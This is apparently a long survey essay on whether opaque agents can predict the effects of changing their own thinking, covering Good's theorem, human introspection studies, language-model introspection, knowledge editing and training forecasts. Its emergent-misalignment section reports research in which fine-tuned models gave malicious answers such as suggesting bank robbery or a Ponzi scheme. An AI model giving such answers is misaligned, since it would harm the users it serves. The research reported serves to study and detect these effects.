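Taking the test improves the agent's prospects because it might change the decision. I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind in 1967, which Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also credits to L. J. Savage's earlier work. It says that an agent never lowers its expected utility by collecting free evidence before it decides. In symbols:

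Σₚ Cr(p) · maxₐ EU(a | p) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Cr(p) · EU(a | p)

Here p ranges over the possible results of an observation, a ranges over the available acts, and EU(a | p) is the expected utility of act a given result p. The left side is the value of observing first and then choosing the best act for each result. The right side is the value of choosing now, which Skyrms defines as the expected utility of the best single act.

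Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof by comparing it to taxes. A government can apply one tax system to the whole country, or it can choose the best system for each state. If everyone lives in exactly one state, choosing state by state gives at least as high a total, because each state does at least as well as it would under the uniform system. The states correspond to the possible results of the observation, and the tax systems to the acts.

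The results must form a partition, just as each person must live in exactly one state for the state totals to add up to the national total. The theorem also requires that the agent maximise expected utility and update by conditionalizing on what it observes, and that looking not affect the events on which the success of its acts depends. Graves extends the theorem to agents that learn from uncertain evidence and update by Richard Jeffrey's rule, which spreads an agent's credence over several possibilities without making the agent certain of any.

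Ahmed and Salow stress that the agent must know beforehand that it is a Bayesian that will conditionalize on what it learns. A fully specified agent can establish this from its program, if it is true, but an opaque agent can at best have evidence for it. If the agent suspects that it will misread the results, its expected utility from looking first may be lower than the formula's left side, so the theorem no longer guarantees that looking is worthwhile.

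### When free evidence makes an agent worse off

*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) studies agents that make systematic errors with information. They take messages at face value, fail to notice when something does not happen, or ignore bad news.

Suppose the states are the water levels in a tank, and an operator gets one truthful message about the level:

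| State | Probability | Message | States the message leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low | 2/7 | "Not high" | 1 and 2 |
| 2. Normal | 3/7 | "Normal" | 2 |
| 3. High | 2/7 | "Not low" | 2 and 3 |

After each message, someone offers the operator an even bet of $1 that the level is normal. The operator updates only on the content of the message. After "not high", he rules out the high level and gives the normal level a probability of 3/7 ÷ (2/7 + 3/7), or 60%, so he accepts the bet. After "not low", he also reaches 60% and accepts. After "normal", he is certain and accepts.

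He therefore always accepts the bet, but he wins only when the level is normal. His average result is:

3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7

If he ignored the messages, he would keep the original probability of 3/7 for the normal level, decline the bet and break even. If he knew how the messages arise, he would see that "not high" comes only when the level is low, because he would otherwise have received "normal". He would accept the bet only after "normal" and gain 3/7 of a dollar on average.

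Good's theorem does not apply to the operator because the sets of states his messages leave open overlap: all three include the normal level. Facts about which message he received would form a partition, but he updates on the message's content. Briggs's proof also assumes a partition, and the operator violates reflection. Before any message arrives, his credence in the normal level is 43%, but he can calculate that it will average 77% afterwards. On the supposition that his later credence in the normal level will be 60%, he can be certain that the level is not normal, since he reaches 60% only when it is low or high.

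Not every failure of this kind makes an agent worse off. In another of Geanakoplos's examples, the ozone layer is either intact or disintegrating, and it gives off gamma rays only if it is disintegrating. Scientists who detect the rays learn that it is disintegrating. When there are no rays, they do not notice the absence and remain unsure. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and a bet on disintegration wins $1 or loses $2. The scientists accept the bet when they detect the rays and decline it otherwise, so they gain 50 cents on average despite making poor use of the evidence. Without the evidence, they would always decline and gain nothing.

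Geanakoplos proves that information can never hurt such an agent, compared with any less detailed partition, if it meets three conditions:

- The agent never rules out the true state.
- If the agent knows something in one state, it also knows it in every state that it then considers possible.
- Whenever two of the sets of states it might be left with overlap, one contains the other.

If any condition fails, there is some decision in which the agent would do better with less information. The tank operator meets the first two conditions but not the third, because "not high" and "not low" overlap at the normal level and neither contains the other.

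An opaque agent may not know whether it handles messages like the operator or like someone who understands where they come from. Let q be its credence that it takes them at face value. The expected value of receiving the messages and then deciding is:

q × (−1/7) + (1 − q) × 3/7 = (3 − 4q)/7

This is positive when q is below 3/4. If q is higher, the agent should prefer an edit that makes it ignore the messages, even though each message is true and free. It should decide this before the first message arrives. Afterwards, an agent of the operator's kind will be at least 60% sure that the bet is a good one.

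### Evidence one cannot identify

Geanakoplos treats overlapping evidence as a result of processing errors. Ahmed and Salow argue that an agent that makes no such errors could still have overlapping evidence. In an example adapted from Timothy Williamson, you glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, and you can tell where it points only to within one position. If it points at 52, you learn that it points at 51, 52 or 53. If it points at 53, you learn that it points at 52, 53 or 54. So when the hand points at 52, your evidence does not rule out that it points at 53, and you cannot be sure what your evidence is.

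Suppose you can buy a bet on an odd position or a bet on an even one. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, you give each bet a 50% chance and buy neither. If you look and the hand is at 52, your evidence leaves open two odd positions and one even one. You become two-thirds confident that the position is odd and buy the bet on odd, which loses. You would buy the losing bet at every other position too, so you know in advance that looking will lose you 60 cents.

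One might object that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this claim is at least as debatable as their description of the clock, so the theorem is not as obvious as it appears. The example also depends on spreading credence evenly over the three positions after looking. Someone who instead gave 80% to the middle one would buy the winning bet, so looking would be a good idea. The example is therefore better evidence that free information could be harmful than that it often is.

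Ahmed and Salow also answer the objection that you cannot act on credences you do not know you have. They use the ancient story of a dog that follows its quarry to a three-way fork, smells that the quarry did not take two of the paths, and sets off down the third without smelling it. The dog acts sensibly on a belief about the quarry, although it probably has no beliefs about its own beliefs. An opaque agent can be rational in the same way. It may also reliably act on misleading evidence, because it does not know which evidence it is acting on.

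### Which rule such an agent should follow

Philosophers disagree about how an agent should update when it may be unsure what its evidence is. Before any evidence arrives, one can rate an updating plan by the expected accuracy of the credences it would produce. When the possible bodies of evidence form a partition, conditionalizing on the content of the evidence is the best plan by this standard. According to Ahmed and Salow, Aaron Bronfman and Miriam Schoenfield have argued that it is not always the best plan in cases like the clock.

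Schoenfield's alternative is to conditionalize on having received the evidence. The tank operator would then conclude from "not high" that the level is low, and he would always be right because every state has its own message. Someone looking at the clock would conclude that the hand points at exactly 52 whenever she learns that it points at 51, 52 or 53. But nobody could carry out that plan by looking at the clock, because someone who sees the hand at 52 cannot tell that her evidence is "51, 52 or 53". An agent may therefore be unable to tell whether it is following the plan that is best in theory.

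Dmitri Gallow argues that if agents can be unsure of their evidence, conditionalization and reflection conflict, as they do for the tank operator. He recommends replacing conditionalization with a rule that, he argues, an agent will follow if its dispositions to learn have the highest expected accuracy. His approach focuses on the dispositions an agent can actually have rather than on the beliefs that the evidence supports.

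Yoaav Isaacs and Jeffrey Sanford Russell start from the fact that people are unreliable at carrying out plans for their own beliefs. Someone who plans to be certain of every truth will end up certain of some falsehoods by mistake, so a good plan has to allow for such mistakes. Suppose the tank operator now understands where the messages come from but misreads one in four. He takes a quarter of the "not high" and "not low" messages for "normal", and a quarter of the "normal" messages for one of the others. When he seems to have read "normal", the probability that the level really is normal is:

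(3/7 × 3/4) ÷ (3/7 × 3/4 + 4/7 × 1/4) = 9/13, or about 69%

A perfect reader would do best by planning to become certain after reading "normal", but this operator does better by planning to become 69% sure. If he accepts the even bet only when he seems to have read "normal", he still gains about 18 cents on average. If he misread half of the messages, he would lose about 7 cents on average and would do better to ignore them.

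Kevin Dorst and his co-authors ask when an agent should leave its decisions to another set of opinions, including its own later ones. They replace reflection with a weaker condition:

E₀(X | E₁(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here E₀(X) is the agent's present estimate of a quantity X, and E₁(X) is its later estimate. The condition must hold for every quantity X and every number t. It resembles the self-trust of a logical inductor. Dorst and his co-authors show that an agent meets this condition exactly when it would be willing to use its later opinions instead of its present ones for any decision.

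The ozone scientists violate reflection but satisfy this weaker condition. If they detect no rays, they will be 50% sure that the ozone layer is disintegrating, although anyone who knew that they had ended up at 50% could infer that it was intact. They satisfy the weaker condition because they know that they will be at least 50% sure in either case, and they are already at 50%. The tank operator fails the weaker condition because he will be at least 60% sure of the normal level whatever happens, so learning that he will be at least 60% sure should leave him at 43%.

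The condition's coverage of every decision is important. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. By this measure, the messages improve the operator's credence in the normal level, reducing his average penalty from about 0.24 to 0.21, but he still loses money on the even bet. An edit that raises an agent's average score on a test can therefore make some of its decisions worse, so the agent has to consider which decisions it will face.

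This dispute is partly about the limits on what an agent can do by trying, and an edit may remove some of them. The tank operator's messages differ, so an engineer could make him conclude directly from "not high" that the level is low. He would then follow Schoenfield's plan without checking whether he was following it. This would not work for the clock unless the engineer also improved the viewer's eyesight, because a glance does not reliably distinguish 52 from 53. To know which kind of edit it needs, an agent has to find out whether its process misuses the information or never receives it.

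## What people and language models know about how they form beliefs

Yudkowsky remarks that humans have "no idea" under what exact circumstances they will believe something. The case for treating people as opaque agents relies on this claim, which psychologists can test. The claim could concern any of three abilities. A juror who believes a witness can report that belief. She may also be able to name its cause, such as the witness's steady voice, and to predict what she would have believed under other conditions, for example if the witness had stammered.

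An agent that is considering a change to its own thinking needs to predict what it will believe under the new conditions the change creates. Naming the causes of its beliefs can help. If the juror knows that a steady voice counts for a lot with her, she can guess that a stammer would have left her less convinced. But she could be right about the cause and wrong about its strength, and so predict the wrong verdict. She learns nothing about where a belief came from by reporting it. In most of the classic experiments, researchers asked people to name causes, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well people predict their own beliefs.

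### How people explain their judgments

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

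Another of their experiments is closer to the juror's situation. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold and intolerant in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that these features had made them like him less, but their dislike of him had made the features seem irritating. In the same way, a juror's belief in a witness might make his voice sound steady to her, and she might then say that she believed him because his voice was steady.

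Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, also compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each detail had affected each rating. The experimenters measured the true effects by comparing readers whose files contained a detail with readers whose files did not. A separate group of observers never saw a file. They answered general questions, such as how someone's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her. The correlations were:

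| Judgment | Readers' reports with true effects | Readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers were slightly more accurate about it, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying common theories about what influences such judgments. These theories work well for intelligence but poorly for liking. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a correct explanation should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description.

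Critics reanalysed the readers' data with different statistics and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own processes. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion less strongly than the table suggests. The comparison with observers is still useful, and researchers now apply it to language models too.

Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions of the results were just as bad, since most of the details they expected to matter had no effect. They also conceded that many of the influences they studied were only partial causes. In one experiment, memorising the words "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of targeted answers rose from 10% to 20%. A student who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it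 may have named the more important cause.

### Better questions and better conditions

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the experimenters in the stocking study may have asked shoppers about the wrong cause. The shoppers may have compared the stockings from left to right, switching their preference to the next pair whenever it was at least as good as the last. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would always lead them to choose the right-most pair. Position would then matter only because it set the order of comparison, and a shopper who denied choosing by position would be more or less right.

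A philosopher who commented on the article asked why, in that case, the shoppers did not mention their rule. She suggested that the stockings gave them no good reason for a preference, so the question encouraged them to invent one. Judging introspection by such cases would be like judging colour vision in dim light. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it is little help to someone who wants to change how she thinks, because she needs to know the causes whether or not that knowledge counts as introspection.

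The accuracy of people's reports also depends on when they give them. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people who think aloud during a task say what they are attending to in short-term memory. On this account, later explanations are less trustworthy because the person has to reconstruct what happened. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people seconds or minutes after the event, and they accepted that interrupting people during a process, or coaching them, might produce more accurate reports.

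Thinking aloud can only capture steps that a person attends to. Someone doing long division can describe each step as she takes it. But George Miller pointed out that a person asked for his mother's maiden name recalls it at once and cannot say how he found it. Similarly, the woman considering the memory operation cannot say how a memory comes to seem vivid and convincing to her, because she never attends to whatever her brain does to make it so.

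The best recent evidence for people's self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices and compared the fitted weights with the reported ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films.

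The researchers also ran the comparison with observers, each of whom saw all of one participant's choices and was paid for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the participants had no such payment. A sample of 147 decision scientists had expected a correlation of only 0.44 for the experiments with homes, and just three guessed 0.80 or higher.

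Some of the high correlations were easy to achieve, since about half of the participants in the experiments with homes used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without those participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

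People who know how much weight they give each factor in a decision can predict some of their choices. Suppose a woman choosing between two flats gives size a weight of 0.6 and quiet a weight of 0.4. If one flat is larger by one unit and the other is quieter by one unit, she will take the larger one. If the other flat is quieter by two units, it will score 0.8 against 0.6, and she will take that one. She can work this out without seeing either flat. But if she wrongly believes that her weight for quiet is 0.2, she will predict that she would take the larger flat in both cases.

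However, Morris and colleagues studied preferences rather than beliefs. They also gave participants a list of the relevant attributes and told them beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, whereas a juror has no list of what might influence her. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' measures, including questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had, predicted it. People who feel that they understand their own choices therefore have little reason to think they are among the accurate ones.

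### People who defend choices they did not make

Another series of experiments suggested that people may not even keep track of what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting what they said later.

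Most people gave reasons readily. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Some reasons could apply only to the face the person had rejected. For example, someone who chose a blonde woman might praise the other woman's dark hair. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Members of the group later found a similar effect with tastes and smells, where people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

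People may notice a swap without reporting it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computerised version of the choice blindness experiment with 64 people and eight swaps each, then told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the pairs involved. In the experiment with colour photographs, participants correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported at the time and wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs. Of the ten people who had never reported a swap, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

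Other studies also find that people identify many more swaps later than they mention immediately. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* tested 87 adolescents, among others, and *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* covers 238 swaps in identification decisions.

| Experiment | Noticed at once | Identified at once or later |
|---|---|---|
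| Faces, Johansson and colleagues | 13% | at most 26% |
| Adolescents | about 10% | 55–58% (later test only) |
| Identification decisions | 19% | 61% |
| Colour photographs, Grassi and colleagues | 56% | 92% |
| Faces, Grassi and colleagues | 60% | 72% |

The case against choice blindness is weaker for faces. In the experiment with faces, participants later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, perhaps because people remember unfamiliar faces badly. Their pupils widened at the swapped faces even when they did not report the swap, which Grassi and colleagues take as a sign of surprise. In an earlier pupil study, a similar response was interpreted as mental effort without awareness. The memory test with photographs is more convincing than the pupil data because the participants could say which pictures had been swapped.

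If this is right, people usually know what they chose, at least when the options are easy to remember. The result suggests that they know less about their reasons. Eight of the ten people who never reported a swap said that they had explained why they chose a picture they had in fact rejected. They sounded as though they were describing a decision, but they had never made it. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the speaker knows why she believes something.

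### Predicting oneself under other conditions

A few of the older experiments tested prediction directly. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some students, they removed a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The cuts had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene. The students who had read the shortened versions then saw the missing passages and predicted that these would have made the scene more moving. Their predictions were almost the same as the mistaken reports of students who had read the full scene, 86% of whom said the description of the crib had increased the scene's impact.

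Bibb Latané and John Darley got a similar result for behaviour. They found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. When they described the experiments to a new group, its members predicted that the presence of others would not affect their own behaviour.

People in these experiments seem to predict their reactions with the same common theories they use to explain them. This works well when the theories are accurate, as they are for judgments of intelligence. It is poorly suited to predicting the effects of an edit to one's own thinking, because people have no common theories about what happens when, for example, a surgeon weakens a particular memory circuit.

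People may also fail to notice a change. In 1970, Bem and McConnell asked people to write essays against their own opinions, while leaving them feeling free to refuse. The writers' opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. A control group, whose opinions had not changed, remembered them accurately. The woman could therefore believe after the operation that she had always weighed her memories in the new way. She would do better to write down some of her beliefs beforehand than to rely on memory to compare them.

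### What language models can report about their own states

Researchers can alter the internal state that a language model is supposed to report. In the most common experiment, they add a pattern that represents some concept to the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

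*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) defines the two rates that matter:

detection rate = P(the model reports an injection | there was one)

false-alarm rate = P(the model reports an injection | there was none)

The paper credits a model with introspective awareness only if its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate. A model that says yes in 40% of trials whether or not there is anything to detect has detected nothing. The paper separately measures how often the model also names the right concept.

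Anthropic tested several of its Claude models in this way. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the released versions almost never gave a false alarm, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had particularly high rates of correct reports. Base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, gave many false alarms, and none gave more correct reports than false alarms. Some variants that Anthropic had trained mainly not to refuse requests also gave many false alarms. The ability therefore depends heavily on the later stages of training, and it may not survive further training.

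Even successful models miss many injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports injecting 500 concepts into a model, which detected only 242 of them in at least 32% of trials. The injected pattern itself accounted for 44% of the variation in detection rates between concepts.

A model's denials can also be misleading. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which by default denied that anything had happened. When the researchers translated its intermediate activations into words, they found clear signs of the injection, which faded in the last layers. When they then gave the model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. The low default rate had mainly shown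 how the model tended to answer, much as silence did in the experiments with swapped photographs.

The model was worse at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept by default and 1.05 bits with the document. If the nine concepts were equally common, perfect answers would carry 3.17 bits.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a broader account of what a model can report, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how each internal activation affects what the model later says, averaged over many contexts. Bownds's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) says the lens identifies a limited set of concepts that the model could put into words, while most of the processing stays automatic and inaccessible.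 Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this set of concepts to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

The comparison comes from global neuronal workspace theory in neuroscience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the reportable concepts in a band of the network's middle layers. Their commentary is not a fully independent check, because they wrote it while the work was still in progress and Anthropic's researchers changed their own report partly in response to the two commentators' questions.

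For self-modification, it matters which contents a model can report. A model that can report thinking of a city may have no access to the processing that brought the city to mind, just as Miller's man was aware of the maiden name but not of the search that found it. The lens also selects concepts by their effect on what the model says. It can show that a concept is available for the model to talk about, but that availability does not make the model's account of its own reasoning accurate.

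### How language models explain and predict their answers

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers and found a clear mismatch with the model's own explanation. To add 36 and 59, the network estimated the sum along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and then combined the results. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its answer described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Like the readers of the job file, it gave the explanation one would generally expect, which was wrong in this case.

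Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour better than an observer can. They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, using records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests it had some information about itself that was not in those records. The method worked for simple tasks but failed for more complex ones.

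Later work tests whether a model can say what would change its answer. In the simplest test, researchers plant a hint in a prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, then remove it and run the same model again. If the answer changes, the hint mattered. Researchers can do this for every answer, while Nisbett and Bellows could only compare averages across different readers, because a person's first reading of a file would affect the second.

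*Would this change your answer?* (2026) collected many experiments of this kind on ordinary prompts and used the results to train two models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own answers. Both models' predictions improved substantially, even for planted hints, which were not part of the training. Earlier training had transferred only narrowly, for example from one kind of hint to another. The paper leaves open whether the models do this by introspection. They may have learned general facts about how edits affect language models, which could be enough to make useful predictions.

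*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that what language models say about themselves is generic. In one experiment, training improved models' reports about their own behaviour on DiscrimEval, a test for discrimination in decisions about people. But the training also made each model more typical, so the average behaviour of other models became a better predictor of its behaviour too. Subtracting this second improvement from the first shows how much the model learned about itself. For example, if the accuracy of a model's self-reports rises from 0.40 to 0.60, while the accuracy of the prediction from other models rises from 0.40 to 0.55, only 0.05 of the improvement is specific to the model.

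### Predicting the effects of training

Further training changes the network itself, while editing a prompt does not, so predicting the effects of training is much closer to the problem the woman faces before her operation.

Training a model to predict its own behavior can also change that behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, every model became far better at predicting a measure of its tendency to agree, but the training also shifted that tendency. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the statements in a questionnaire, and its makers train it to answer "70%" when asked how often it agrees. If the training also changes its other answers, so that it now agrees with only 60% of the statements, its answer of "70%" matches the training target but is ten percentage points too high.

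The makers could go back to the original model and train it to answer "60%" instead. This new model might agree with 62% of the statements, and a third attempt could come closer. The procedure settles on an accurate self-description only if each round of training changes the behaviour little. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that the less the training shifted a model's behaviour, the closer the model's predictions came to the target. It also recommends comparing a model's predictions with its behaviour after the training, because comparing them with its old behaviour exaggerates its self-knowledge.

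Binder and colleagues deliberately changed a model's behaviour by training it further. The model still predicted its own behaviour fairly well, and its predictions shifted with the change. This suggests that a model can predict its new behaviour after a change has happened. But an agent deciding whether to accept a change has to make such predictions beforehand.

None of these experiments tests whether a model can predict, before training, how it will answer questions afterward. Researchers could easily set up such a test. They could describe the planned training to the model, record its predictions of its answers to a set of questions, train it and then ask the questions. The predictions would show self-knowledge only if they were more accurate than both a forecast that nothing will change and the predictions of a second model given the same description. Without the second comparison, a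 good score might only reflect general knowledge about how training affects models.

### How far "no idea" overstates the case

In choices like those between flats, many people know fairly well what matters to them, and know it better than someone who has watched them choose. They can use this knowledge to predict what they would do if the flats were different. "No idea" is therefore too strong for people, but Yudkowsky's remark was about the exact circumstances of belief, and the experiments support him on that. Even the most accurate participants gave approximate weights for nine attributes that someone else had listed, and they often misdescribed how they combined the attributes.

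Some language models can detect a planted concept much more often than chance, and some can learn to predict how a change to a prompt will affect their answers. Both abilities are inconsistent and depend on training, and it is often unclear whether a model is using knowledge of itself or of language models in general.

The remark is closest to the truth about what matters most for self-modification, which is knowing how a change would affect one's beliefs. The woman may be able to say how much she trusts a vivid memory compared with a photograph, but no experiment gives her reason to think she can predict what she would believe with an altered circuit. A model's makers have one advantage over her surgeon, since they can train a copy and question it before deciding what to do with the original.

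## What happens when the insides of an opaque system are edited

Researchers have edited language models and tested the results often enough to show how well people and models predict the effects. In most of these experiments, people rather than the system chose the edit, so the results bear on self-modification only indirectly. They are relevant because an agent that edits itself has to make the same kind of prediction.

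### Editing a single fact

The most modest edits are meant to change one fact without affecting the rest of the model. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and replace the object. In an example from *RIPPLECOT* (2024), the edit changes an answer from "American" to "British".

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe two ways to change a fact stored in a language model. Some methods try to find the weights that hold the fact and change them directly. Others write new training text about the fact and let ordinary training adjust the weights. Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method of the first kind in 2022. They disturb the network's processing of the subject's name until it gives the wrong answer, then restore one activation at a time to see which ones bring the right answer back.

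A simplified version of the next step shows why side effects are hard to avoid. Suppose that a layer of the network represents a woman named Anna by a list of numbers k, and multiplies it by a table of weights W to get Wk, which leads to the answer "American". The editor wants the layer to produce v, which leads to "British". This change is enough:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Here kᵀ is k written as a row, and k·k is the sum of its squared entries. The new weights give exactly v for Anna. For anyone else, whom the layer represents by j, the output changes by:

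(v − Wk) × (k·j) / (k·k)

If the fraction is 0.1, that person's output moves a tenth as much as Anna's. The edit therefore also affects whatever the network represents by similar numbers, even things logically unrelated to Anna's nationality. Published methods add corrections to protect other facts, but they still change weights that many facts share.

The opposite failure is that the edit does not spread far enough. If an edit makes Anna a British citizen, the answer to "What is the capital of Anna's country?" should become London. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for such consequences. It also covers facts that should stay the same and questions that refer to the subject by another name. According to *RIPPLECOT*, edited models did worst on questions that combine two facts, like the one about the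 capital. In other tests, performance fell further as the number of steps increased.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses the same term, ripple effect, for damage to the model's memory of other facts, which editors want to eliminate. A good edit has to change everything that follows from the new fact and nothing else, but no one has a general method for listing what follows. RippleEdits checks only facts close to the edited one, and the paper that introduced it acknowledges that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

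These tests are old, but newer training experiments show related gaps. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and a 2026 finding that models fail to learn negations from their training text.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a much larger side effect when they fine-tuned several language models, meaning that they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that had a security hole. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025),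 the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model specialised for code.

In their controls, training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on programming tasks was not enough to cause it. The insecure code was not enough either, because the misalignment largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the text was nearly identical in the two cases but the implied intent was different.

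Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to get money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

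The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions researchers ask. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained narrowly on medicine, finance or sports answered 168 questions from outside their training area, eight times each. They gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

Specialists seem not to have expected any of this. Hunter and colleagues include emergent misalignment among the cases in which researchers have "repeatedly been surprised" by what models learn. Wang and colleagues suggest why. People would describe the training as "producing insecure code" and the result as "being generally evil", and nothing in the first description would lead someone to expect the second.

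The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested which of these affected behaviour. One of the strongest was active in text about morally dubious characters, and they named it the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. On this account, the model already represented a malicious character, and training on bad advice of any kind made the model act more like that character.

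Later work supports this explanation but also shows that correctly identifying the cause does not guarantee an effective intervention. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a small set of directions in the activations that exist before fine-tuning, and finds that fine-tuning on any of four unrelated kinds of bad data uses them. When the researchers removed these directions from the activations during training, the rate of misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but when they removed them from the weight updates, it was still 26.6%. Editing the weights after training also left the disposition in place.

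Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same content did.

The effect of such training also depends on the state of the model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, so a forecast based only on the training data would have got even the direction of the change wrong for some of them.

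### Forecasting the effects of training

Surprise at a result is weak evidence, because few people wrote down a prediction beforehand. In autumn 2026, two groups published experiments that did record forecasts. These experiments come close to the test missing from the earlier work on self-knowledge. In that test, a model predicts how further training will change its answers.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given fault, such as deception or flattery. Forecasters are scored by how often they give a higher probability to a case where the fault increased than to one where it did not, so random guessing scores 0.5.

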